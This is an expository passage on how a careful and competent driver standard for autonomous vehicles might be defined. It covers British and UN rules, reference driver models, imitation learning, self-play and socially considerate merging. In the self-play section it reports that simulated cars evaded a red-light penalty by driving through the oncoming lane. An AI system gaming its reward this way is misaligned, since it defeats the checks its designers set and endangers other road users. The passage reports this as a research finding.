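Driving examiners already assess whether people drive carefully and competently. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to autonomous vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone proficient enough to enter the training programme for examiners at the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. This definition is unusually concrete because an authority can find such people and watch them drive, but most licence holders probably could not meet it.

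Four of the draft's ten principles matter most for socially compliant driving. The last column of the table applies them to the ramp.

| Principle | What the car should do | What it might mean on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Give priority to traffic in the lane and match its speed, within the limit |
| 5 | Behave predictably, in a way others understand, and signal its intentions clearly | Indicate early and commit to merging ahead or behind |
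| 7 | Interact safely with everyone, and be considerate around those most at risk | Leave extra room for a motorcyclist |
| 10 | Suit the territory where it operates, using representative data for any comparison with human drivers | Compare its merging with that of law-abiding British drivers on similar ramps |

Principle 1 gives the Highway Code more weight for self-driving cars than it has for human drivers. The "should" in rule 259 is only advice to them, but the transport secretary would have to consider it when authorising a self-driving car.

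Principle 7 names pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people as road users who need consideration. The list is not exhaustive, but it gives little reason to include a motorist in the main lane who only has to slow down.

Under Principle 10, data from human drivers must represent drivers in Great Britain who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This requirement distinguishes this view from the view that a car should drive as people do. A developer could not record everyone who used a ramp for a month and treat the average as good driving. It also could not use following distances from Los Angeles freeways without showing that they suited British roads.

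The filter can bring principles 1 and 5 into conflict, and the draft does not rank the principles. If most traffic in the main lane is speeding, few drivers may obey the limit, and the others may not expect them to merge as slowly as they do. The car would then satisfy principle 1 but follow principle 5 less closely.

The department also assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This does not necessarily follow because, as the department acknowledges, autonomous vehicles may drive differently from people and introduce different risks. A car could pass every behavioural test and then fail in a way that no examiner thought to check, because no person would fail that way. The Act therefore also requires the transport secretary to monitor the vehicles and report on their performance every year.

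### The UN rules and the on-ramp

On 24 June 2026, a week after the British draft appeared, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems that use the same standard. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum held two votes on identical rules because two international agreements on vehicles have different members. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement and voted for a matching Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement.

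News reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date at about one month after adoption, while CTV News quoted a UN official who expected January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026) supports the later date for Regulation 185. The notice, dated 30 July, gives the agreement's members six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

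Regulation 185 requires, "as a general concept", that an automated system be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but it sets no single pass mark for this. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that this approach leaves countries some flexibility in how they apply the rules.

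Officials are also writing guidance on how to interpret the rules, and the World Forum may adopt this guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Under a proposed passage, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would achieve. They could compare their system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both. The guidance would not treat any of these approaches as better than the others.

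Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the regulation concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. If it were read too strictly, a car could be unable to leave an on-ramp, since almost any merge into a dense lane makes someone adjust their speed. Britain proposed guidance in April 2026 to prevent this reading, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the guidance, the requirement would "allow normal interaction", including interactions that make other road users adapt their speed. The examples are using on-ramps, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns, where a driver has to find a gap in oncoming traffic.

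So the car may merge ahead of a human driver who then has to ease off. How much it may make that driver slow down depends on what counts as normal. Lifting off the accelerator for a second is surely normal and an emergency stop surely isn't, but an approval authority would have to judge the cases in between. The paragraph could also count against an overcautious car that stopped at the end of the ramp to wait for a perfect gap and blocked everyone behind it.

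### Two model drivers in an earlier regulation

An authority that wants a firmer test than judgement can compare the car with a reference driver model, which simulates how a careful and competent driver would respond. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, No. 157, contains two such models to help authorities decide which crashes a human driver could have prevented. Authorities run the model and the automated system through the same simulated situations. If the model avoids a crash, the system should avoid it too.

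In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) explain both models and test them on cut-ins, in which a vehicle moves abruptly into the lane just ahead. The merge fits this scenario if the roles are reversed, so that the autonomous car is in the main lane and a human driver cuts in from the side.

In the competent and careful driver model (CCDM), the driver ignores another car's sideways movement until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

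If the time to collision is already short enough, the other car's sideways movement in metres before the CCDM brakes is:

s = 0.375 + 1.15u

Here u is the other car's sideways speed in metres per second, and 1.15 seconds is the total delay. Suppose that car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, so its side is 0.85 metres from the lane marking. When the CCDM brakes, the car is about 10 centimetres over the marking if u is 0.5 m/s, and about 68 centimetres over if u is 1 m/s. The more abrupt the cut-in, the further the car has moved across before the model brakes, whereas a careful driver would presumably react faster to an abrupt cut-in.

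The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It is "fuzzy" because it scores danger from 0 to 1 instead of treating it as either present or absent. One score measures how strongly the situation calls for defensive driving, and the other measures how imminent a crash is. While the second score is zero, braking rises with the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces 2 m/s². If a crash is imminent, the FSM can brake at up to 6 m/s². Neither model can steer.

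Olleja and colleagues tested the models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They reconstructed each cut-in from video and radar, then replaced the human driver's evasive action with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
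| Typical timing compared with the human driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways relatively quickly, which fits the calculation above. The FSM, by contrast, sometimes reacted too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. On a busy road, it could brake for cars that are only drifting within their lanes.

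The human drivers' perfect record proves little, because the researchers chose near-crashes, which by definition ended without a crash. The CCDM's delays in reacting are better evidence. Two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average or even below-average drivers than to careful and competent ones. If so, a model of a careful and competent driver should have reacted earlier than these drivers did, but the CCDM usually reacted later.

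If the model driver reacts too slowly, a crash that a good driver would have avoided may count as unpreventable, and an unsafe system may win approval. If the model anticipates hazards too well, a system may fail for a crash that no person could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues want regulators to check when the model responds as well as whether it crashes.

### NIEON and ReD

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has built two reference drivers of its own. Both are based on the idea that people expect other vehicles to behave in certain ways and respond when they are surprised. NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict", models when a sober driver who is watching the hazard would react. A newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), also covers what the driver does next, according to Waymo's announcement.

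Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's system with the NIEON model. They reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of human driving around Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, first with Waymo's system and then with NIEON. Across 16 such conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for NIEON, and did better than NIEON in every case.

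NIEON is a demanding benchmark, because no real person is always attentive and always performs equally well. But a difference of two prevented crashes in 16 is small, and the comparison starts once a conflict has begun, so it does not test whether either driver would have avoided the conflict.

ReD applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep surprise low. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how the simulated driver works:

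1. **Perceiving.** The driver sees how large another vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing, which researchers call looming. From these it estimates distance and speed. It cannot detect looming below a threshold.
2. **Predicting.** The model generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and favours those that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane or yielding. Without this bias, every car in the next lane would look like a threat. If the other vehicle breaks a norm, the model stops assuming that it will behave.
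3. **Accumulating surprise.** The model keeps checking how badly the current plan fits the driver's preferences, which include avoiding a collision, making progress and not braking harshly. It adds up the mismatch over time, and the driver sticks to the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
4. **Choosing a manoeuvre.** The model then samples new plans and picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy". This score is lower when a plan's predicted results suit the driver's preferences and when the plan would provide useful information. The model considers only a limited number of plans, like a person under pressure, and the driver needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

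Looming, the rate at which a vehicle's visual angle grows as the gap closes, explains why people can be slow to notice a distant car braking. For a vehicle straight ahead, looming is roughly Wv/d², where W is the vehicle's width, v is the closing speed and d is the distance. At the same closing speed, doubling the distance cuts looming to a quarter.

In one simulation, two cars travelled at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to change plans, and 0.2 to move from one pedal to the other, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. The CCDM would begin its fixed delay as soon as a car crossed a line, but ReD's delay depends on how visible and threatening the change is.

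Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand until one set of values reproduced human behaviour in two kinds of emergency. In the first, the car ahead brakes suddenly. Over 896 simulations, ReD's braking response times rose with the gap between the cars, much as an earlier analysis of many studies had found for people. It crashed only when the gap was half a second, which was shorter than any in the human data.

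In the other emergency, an oncoming car swerves towards the driver's lane. The human data came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 responses for each of three angles. When the car crossed at a steep angle, most people avoided it by steering towards the opposite lane. At the shallowest angle, the car came only partly into their lane, and they typically steered towards the shoulder. At the middle angle, the car headed straight for them, and most of them crashed. ReD followed the same pattern and crashed in 82.3% of its runs at the middle angle. Its timing was less accurate, and at the shallowest angle it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

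The researchers then tested the model on a third emergency, using data they had not used to fit it. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right on a red light into the path of drivers who had a green light. The researchers used only each participant's first encounter, because people soon learned to expect the danger. They report that, with its parameters unchanged, the model closely reproduced the main effects in both this study and the Leeds one. This is better evidence than the first two comparisons, where the researchers could adjust the parameters to fit the data.

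These results support ReD as a model of how people respond in emergencies. Waymo makes the stronger claim that it is a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver. The fit to the Leeds data cannot establish this, because most participants crashed at the middle angle, and someone has to decide whether their performance is good enough to be a standard. The model's competence is also adjustable. When Schumann and colleagues had it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate at that angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. Choosing between these two versions of the model, like choosing the braking values in RSS, is partly a judgement about what society should expect.

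### Whose careful driver?

Carmakers and consumer advocates both complain that the standard is too vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, told the US road-safety regulator that the draft global rules did not define the human baseline or a way to show that a system equals it. It warned that making the standard law too early could add ambiguity, though it supported adopting the rules internationally. Consumer Reports told the same regulator that comparison with a hypothetical driver is a sound starting point but "insufficient without objective evaluation criteria".

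This matters most in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal safety standards must be objective. A carmaker cannot easily certify that its vehicle is careful. The Alliance also objected to the draft's provision that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which it considered unachievable because sensors can be obscured and other road users can be unpredictable. That provision was stricter than the human standard, since even careful and competent drivers sometimes make mistakes.

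Supporters favour a general standard partly because it can survive changes in technology. AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, prefers rules about what a system must achieve to rules about its sensors or algorithms. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the beginning of a framework that will need refinement. Courts have also applied the standard to human drivers without a formula. However, a court considers one drive after the event, with evidence about what happened, while an approval authority has to consider every drive the vehicle might make.

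The vagueness also lets developers define the driver they will be compared with. Waymo created NIEON, which its own system then outperformed. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Waymo has responded by being open about ReD, which it developed with researchers at TU Delft. It published the work in *Nature Communications*, released the research code for non-commercial use, and is discussing common benchmarks with regulators and standards organisations. This lets outsiders find faults in the model, but does not require other companies to use it.

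An official benchmark is not necessarily better. The CCDM is in a UN regulation, but Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for its parameter values. Their test suggests that regulators should validate any benchmark against real emergencies before relying on it.

A harder problem for the reference models is that avoiding crashes is only a small part of driving well with others. In the tests of ReD, the other vehicle never reacted to the simulated driver, but on the ramp, the autonomous car and the human driver in the main lane keep reacting to each other. If the car hesitates and the human driver has to slow down gently, no emergency occurs, so a model of emergency responses doesn't apply. Waymo says ReD can also represent how a driver anticipates risks before a conflict begins, and that researchers could extend it to interactions between road users.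 But the published tests cover only emergencies.

Direct assessment of behaviour works better for these ordinary encounters. An examiner in the car could mark it down for hesitating on the ramp even if nobody came close to a crash, and the British principle on predictability would give grounds for this. The result would depend on how much hesitation the examiner considers too much, and two examiners might disagree.

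## The view that a car should drive as people do

In the third view, the standard for everything a car does is how people actually drive. If two examiners disagree about whether a car hesitated too long on a ramp, for example, they could watch how long ordinary drivers hesitate there. To build a car that meets this standard, engineers need recordings of traffic more than a list of rules or a model of an ideal driver.

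### The case for copying people

The human driver in the main lane has years of practice at predicting other human drivers but little or none at predicting software. That practice helps only if the autonomous car on the ramp moves roughly as a person would. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers who follow informal norms are easier to recognise and predict, which simplifies everyone else's decisions.

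Recordings also contain know-how that nobody has managed to write down. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that they have yet to find a general algorithm that determines whether a car yielded at a stop line, though most drivers could tell at a glance. Recordings of thousands of merges show how early drivers make room and how much they slow down, and engineers can use them without defining "yielding".

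Engineers who train driving software without human examples also have to rule out behaviour that no person would consider. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that software trained only to reach a destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

### Copying actions and copying whole drives

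The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Engineers collect pairs of a situation s and the action a that a human driver took in it. They then adjust the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a cloned policy at Waymo that chose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. Their recordings showed where cars went but not how drivers used the wheel and pedals, so they first calculated which actions would have produced each movement.

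Other methods compare whole drives. The policy drives in a simulator, and training brings its mix of situations and actions closer to the mix in the recordings. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to tell simulated driving from recorded driving, and the policy learns to make the two harder to distinguish. If 60% of recorded drivers merged ahead and 40% merged behind, a policy that always merged ahead would not match them, even if each merge looked human.

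### A plan that nobody would drive

Suppose a human driver in the main lane holds a steady 20 m/s, and a car on the ramp starts level with them at the same speed. In the recordings, half the merging drivers accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and are 16 metres ahead of the main-lane driver after eight seconds. The other half slow down at the same rate and end up 16 metres behind. A model trained to predict a single path with the smallest average squared error will predict the mean of the two, which keeps a constant speed and puts the car exactly alongside the main-lane driver at the end of the ramp.

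Multi-modal prediction avoids this by giving probabilities to several distinct futures. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a Waymo model that does this in much the same way as a language model predicts text. It divides movement into small steps and predicts each one from those before it:

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = p(A₁ | S) × p(A₂ | A₁, S) × … × p(A_T | A₁, …, A_T₋₁, S)

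S is the scene, and A₁ to A_T are the movements of up to eight road users at successive moments. If the model samples a first step in which the car speeds up, the next steps depend on that first step, and recorded drivers who had started to speed up mostly continued. Many sampled futures should therefore form two clusters, one of merges ahead and one of merges behind. The planner can then choose a path from either cluster and avoid the path between them, which nobody would drive.

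### Deriving human behaviour from perceived risk

Imitation reproduces what drivers do without explaining it. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) tried to derive this behaviour from the principle that drivers try to keep the risk they perceive below a personal threshold, rather than minimise it. For example, a driver who is slightly off-centre in a wide lane feels safe enough and does not correct the steering.

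The model calculates perceived risk by laying a grid over the road. Each object has a cost for how dangerous it would be to hit. The model multiplies this cost by the driver's sense of how likely the car is to end up at that point, then adds up the results. This sense of likelihood, the Driver's Risk Field, is highest at the car and fades along its predicted path. Its height at distance s is:

a(s) = p(s − vt)²

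Here v is the car's speed, t is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and p sets how steep the field is. The field ends at s = vt, so with a look-ahead of three seconds, for example, it reaches 60 metres at 20 m/s and 30 metres at 10 m/s. It also widens with distance and with sharper steering, because people are less certain where the car will go.

This makes the simulated driver slow down in narrow lanes, cut corners on tight bends and keep a nearly constant time gap behind other cars, without a separate rule for each. Kolekar and colleagues set the parameters using one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and another ten times at a higher speed. They then compared the model's behaviour with published studies of seven situations, including overtaking and oncoming traffic. The model matched the main trends in those studies, though the researchers did not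 compare exact paths.

The model also made some mistakes very unlike a human driver's. After overtaking, it did not return fully to its own lane, because it could not hit anything in an empty oncoming lane. It would speed up at a junction because there is more open road there. Its field extends only forwards, so when joining from a ramp it would calculate no risk from a driver coming up behind.

Later models of merging handle some of this. In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, each simulated driver forms a belief about where the other is heading and makes a new plan when the risk becomes too high. In a simplified merge, the model reproduced who went first, the safety margins pairs of drivers kept, and how each driver used the controls. An earlier version, in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, produced more aggressive or more conservative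 merging when its developers changed the drivers' risk thresholds.

### How copying fails

A cloned policy can predict human actions well and still drive badly, because its small errors take it into situations the recordings do not cover. *OPTED* (2026), a method for correcting such policies, describes how these errors compound. Suppose the policy accelerates slightly too little on the ramp and reaches the halfway point at 17 m/s, when nearly all recorded drivers were doing at least 20. It has few examples to follow there, so its next action is likely to be worse. By the end of the ramp, it may be in a position no recorded driver was in.

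One remedy is to let the policy drive, ask an expert (a person or another program) what it should have done in each situation it reached, and add the answers to the training data. The original recording is of limited help. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the openpilot driving software, notes that once the car leaves the human's path, the recording describes a different place and moment in the traffic, so its method then uses the recording only for the car's sideways position in the lane. In 31 of 35 collisions for which the human's timing was known, the software was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds.

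Causal confusion is a different problem, in which a policy learns that two things go together in the recordings but not which one causes the other. For example, a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now. A policy that can detect its own deceleration may therefore learn to brake because it is already braking, rather than because the gap has closed. Such a policy would predict recorded drives well, but on a real ramp, one unnecessary touch of the brakes could bring the car to a stop.

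### Adding a penalty for crashes

Lu and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They scored the policy on safety, measured by whether it kept clear of other vehicles and the road edge, and on how closely it matched the human driver's actions. Both scores guided the policy in situations with plenty of recorded examples, but in unfamiliar ones it relied mainly on the safety score.

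The researchers also trained a classifier to estimate how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss, so they could test the policies on the hardest scenes. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
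|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning cut failures on the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Across all scenes, the combination did no better than that method and covered less distance. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, and in one example the car slowed down in a junction and was hit from behind.

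The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react, which affects these figures. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined policy that Lu and colleagues examined, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car departed from the human's path. Real drivers might have braked. But a penalty for collisions does not by itself teach a car to merge, and seven of the 40 failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, compared with none of the 40 they examined for adversarial imitation.

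### More data and better examples

By 2025, researchers had much more data for training models to imitate human drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. Their model's prediction error fell as a power law of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by about the same proportion. The model also drove better in simulation, which matters because models that predicted well had not always driven well. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites other large studies that found similarly steady gains.

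Steady gains can still require large amounts of data. Cornelisse and colleagues tested an imitation model called SMART among replayed human traffic. It caused a collision in 3.3% of scenes when trained on 30 hours of recordings and in 1.6% when trained on 52 days, so halving the rate took about 40 times as much data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need so much data because the less common kinds of driving seldom appear in it.

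Developers therefore also look for more useful examples. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving model on moments when a person took over from the software. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of difficult simulated scenes. Training it to copy the takeovers raised this to 75.3%, and training it on corrected versions raised it to 81.6%. The people who took over evidently did not always do the best thing, which counts against treating human driving as the target.

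Other developers fine-tune imitation models with rewards, as Lu and colleagues did. *Apollo World* (2026) adds penalties for collisions because imitation does not directly penalise them, but keeps some imitation in the training so that the car stays close to recorded behaviour. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a policy can drift during fine-tuning and end up worse than the imitation policy it started from.

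### Humanlike driving without human examples

All these methods are based on the assumption that a car needs human examples to drive in a humanlike way. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* by training a policy without any recordings of human driving. They used self-play, in which software learns by interacting with copies of itself. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow, and together these road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. The researchers varied the reward for each road user, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. The simulated drivers also learned to zipper merge, which nobody had programmed them to do.

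The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In a separate test among cautious copies of itself, it drove about three million kilometres between incidents. That distance is less impressive because the policy never met drivers with different habits in the test.

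The evidence that the self-play policy drove like a person is weaker. On a Waymo benchmark for realistic traffic, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation model listed and 0.72 for recorded human drivers. But a policy that left every vehicle stationary scored 0.50. The self-play policy fell furthest short of human drivers on speed, scoring 0.26 to their 0.56.

The researchers also built human knowledge into the training by rewarding the policy for staying centred in its lane and facing the right way, and penalising it for running red lights and stop signs. So the result shows that software can learn to avoid crashes without copying anyone, but not that human conventions emerge by themselves.

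Sisask and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the approach supports this distinction. They trained smaller models on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and did not penalise cars for ignoring stop lines, which on their map mostly meant "give way". None of the 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to coordinate with each other, but not by Estonian priority rules. A car trained this way might merge from a ramp as if a human driver would make room, because copies of itself usually did in training.

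Some cars also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. The penalty applied only when a car crossed the stop line in its own lane, so they drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

Cornelisse and colleagues found that a little human data goes a long way towards fixing such habits. They first trained a behaviour-cloning model on a small sample of human driving, then used it as an anchor for self-play:

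training loss = self-play loss + λ × average difference between the anchor's choices and the policy's

The number λ sets how strongly the anchor pulls the policy towards human choices. The reward consisted only of a point for reaching the destination and a point off for a collision or leaving the road.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | Best imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
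| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The anchored cars also took longer to complete their journeys, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. In the researchers' videos, they kept more distance and cut in less often. Adding more human data did not raise the realism score further. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar idea but anchors its cars to a much larger model of human driving.

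The 30-minute figure slightly understates how much the method relies on recordings, because the simulator also took its roads, starting positions and destinations from them. The tests also replayed recorded human traffic, which could not react to the car. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Even so, the results suggest that a car can learn most of its skill from simulation and needs human examples mainly to learn conventions, such as who usually gives way.

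A practical objection to self-play is weakening. Yin (2026) notes in *Pictura* that the cars in Gigaflow received exact information about their surroundings, which on-board sensors can hardly supply. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains cars on simulated camera images instead. Like Gigaflow, it used no recordings of human driving, and it achieved the best results so far on one benchmark of simulated driving.

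### Whose driving to copy

Recordings of ordinary drivers include speeding and tailgating. Behaviour cloning cannot distinguish these habits, which may just not have caused a crash yet, from habits that help others predict what the car will do.

Drivers also differ from place to place. Lu and colleagues' recordings came from San Francisco, and Baniodeh and colleagues' from cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A car trained on more data from those cities would not learn how New Zealanders take turns at a merge. Cornelisse and colleagues' result offers some hope that a small local sample would be enough, but their recordings all came from American cities.

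Passengers may not want a car that drives as they do. Kolekar and colleagues cite a study that played recorded drives back to drivers, who preferred the style they thought was their own. This is weaker support for imitation than it seems, because people can be wrong about how they drive. Someone who tailgates but thinks they are careful might choose a calmer car and believe it was copying them. Passengers also have less control than drivers and less warning of what the car will do, so a firm merge that feels normal at the wheel may alarm a passenger in the back. A manufacturer using a risk-based model could allow for this by setting the car's risk threshold lower than the owner's.

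An obvious reply to these problems is to copy only good drivers, which developers already do to some extent. To ensure quality, Baniodeh and colleagues used only driving by Waymo's safety drivers, who supervise its test vehicles. Britain's draft safety principles would filter comparison data in a similar way.

Imitating good drivers requires someone to decide which drivers are good, and a method for imitating them doesn't determine this. A developer who selects drivers with no crashes will include tailgaters who have been lucky. Selecting drivers who keep a set distance means relying on explicit rules again, as RSS does, and asking examiners to choose means returning to the standard of the careful and competent driver. When the company makes the selection itself, as Waymo did, outsiders may not know what standard it applied.

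Copying only selected drivers also weakens the argument that a car is easier to predict if it drives as people do. Drivers in the main lane have learned to predict ordinary drivers, including those who speed up to squeeze in ahead. A car that copies only professional safety drivers may leave longer gaps and wait more often than most people merging from a ramp, and so be harder to predict.

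## The view that a car should weigh other road users' interests

An autonomous car that merges ahead of a human driver saves its own passengers time but may delay the driver. It can merge at a safe distance, in a way that would satisfy a driving examiner, and much as other people would. On the fourth view, it should also weigh the time its passengers save against the time the driver loses, because road space is shared. When one vehicle takes a gap, another can't use it, so a good driver considers how a manoeuvre affects everyone involved.

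### Why selfish planning became a problem

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that cars need to be considerate because planning software has improved. Older software predicted where people would go and kept the car out of their way. It was designed only for the car's own safety and progress, but nobody suffered from this because the car drove timidly. Newer software also predicts how people will respond to the car. If it predicts that a driver in the main lane will brake rather than crash, the car can cut in. Such cars cut people off or creep forward at junctions to go first. Better predictions make this worse, so Sun and colleagues propose that the car's goal should also include limiting inconvenience to other people.

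### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure how much people care about others' outcomes by asking them to divide rewards with someone else. Suppose the choice is between $8 for you and $4 for a stranger, or $7 each. An egoistic person takes the $8. A prosocial person prefers $7 each, which gives the pair more in total. A competitive person also takes the first option, but for the $4 lead. The measure is called social value orientation (SVO), and Schwarting and colleagues express it as an angle φ:

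U = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward)

U is the utility that the person or car tries to maximise. On the ramp, suppose merging ahead costs the human driver 3 seconds and the car nothing, while waiting costs the car 4 seconds and the driver nothing. If each second of delay counts as −1, then:

U(ahead) = −3 sin φ

U(wait) = −4 cos φ

The car waits when tan φ is greater than 4/3, which means an angle above about 53°.

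| Orientation | φ | U(ahead) | U(wait) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 2.1 | −2.8 | Ahead |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | −4 | Ahead |
| Prosocial | 45° | −2.1 | −2.8 | Ahead |
| More altruistic | 60° | −2.6 | −2 | Wait |
| Fully altruistic | 90° | −3 | 0 | Wait |

At 45° the car weighs both delays equally and still goes first, because going first causes a total delay of three seconds and yielding would cause four. Prosocial driving therefore does not always mean yielding.

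The answer also depends on whose delays the car counts. If it includes a second driver in the main lane who would lose 2 seconds, merging ahead delays others by a total of 5 seconds. The threshold falls to about 39°, and the prosocial car waits. If it also includes someone behind it on the ramp who would lose 4 seconds while it waited, the threshold rises to about 76° and the car merges ahead.

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models traffic at a congested bottleneck. To handle larger numbers of people, it replaces the other driver's reward with the marginal social cost, which is the extra delay that one more vehicle adds to the whole system by choosing a given strategy. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to route choice. When the researchers included a car's effect on others in its reward, the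 simulated traffic reached the best overall arrangement faster.

### Reading the other driver's angle

A car on the ramp also has to predict whether the human driver will make room. Schwarting and colleagues' software predicts how a driver with each of many possible angles would move, then favours the angles whose predictions come closest to the driver's actual path. It treats the encounter as a game and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the game's rewards from recorded human driving.

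The researchers tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges from an American highway. Compared with a baseline that assumed drivers treat each other as moving obstacles, modelling the merge as a game between egoists reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. In one merge, the driver in the main lane kept the gap closed and looked egoistic. A few seconds later the driver dropped back and looked prosocial, then closed up again once the other car was in.

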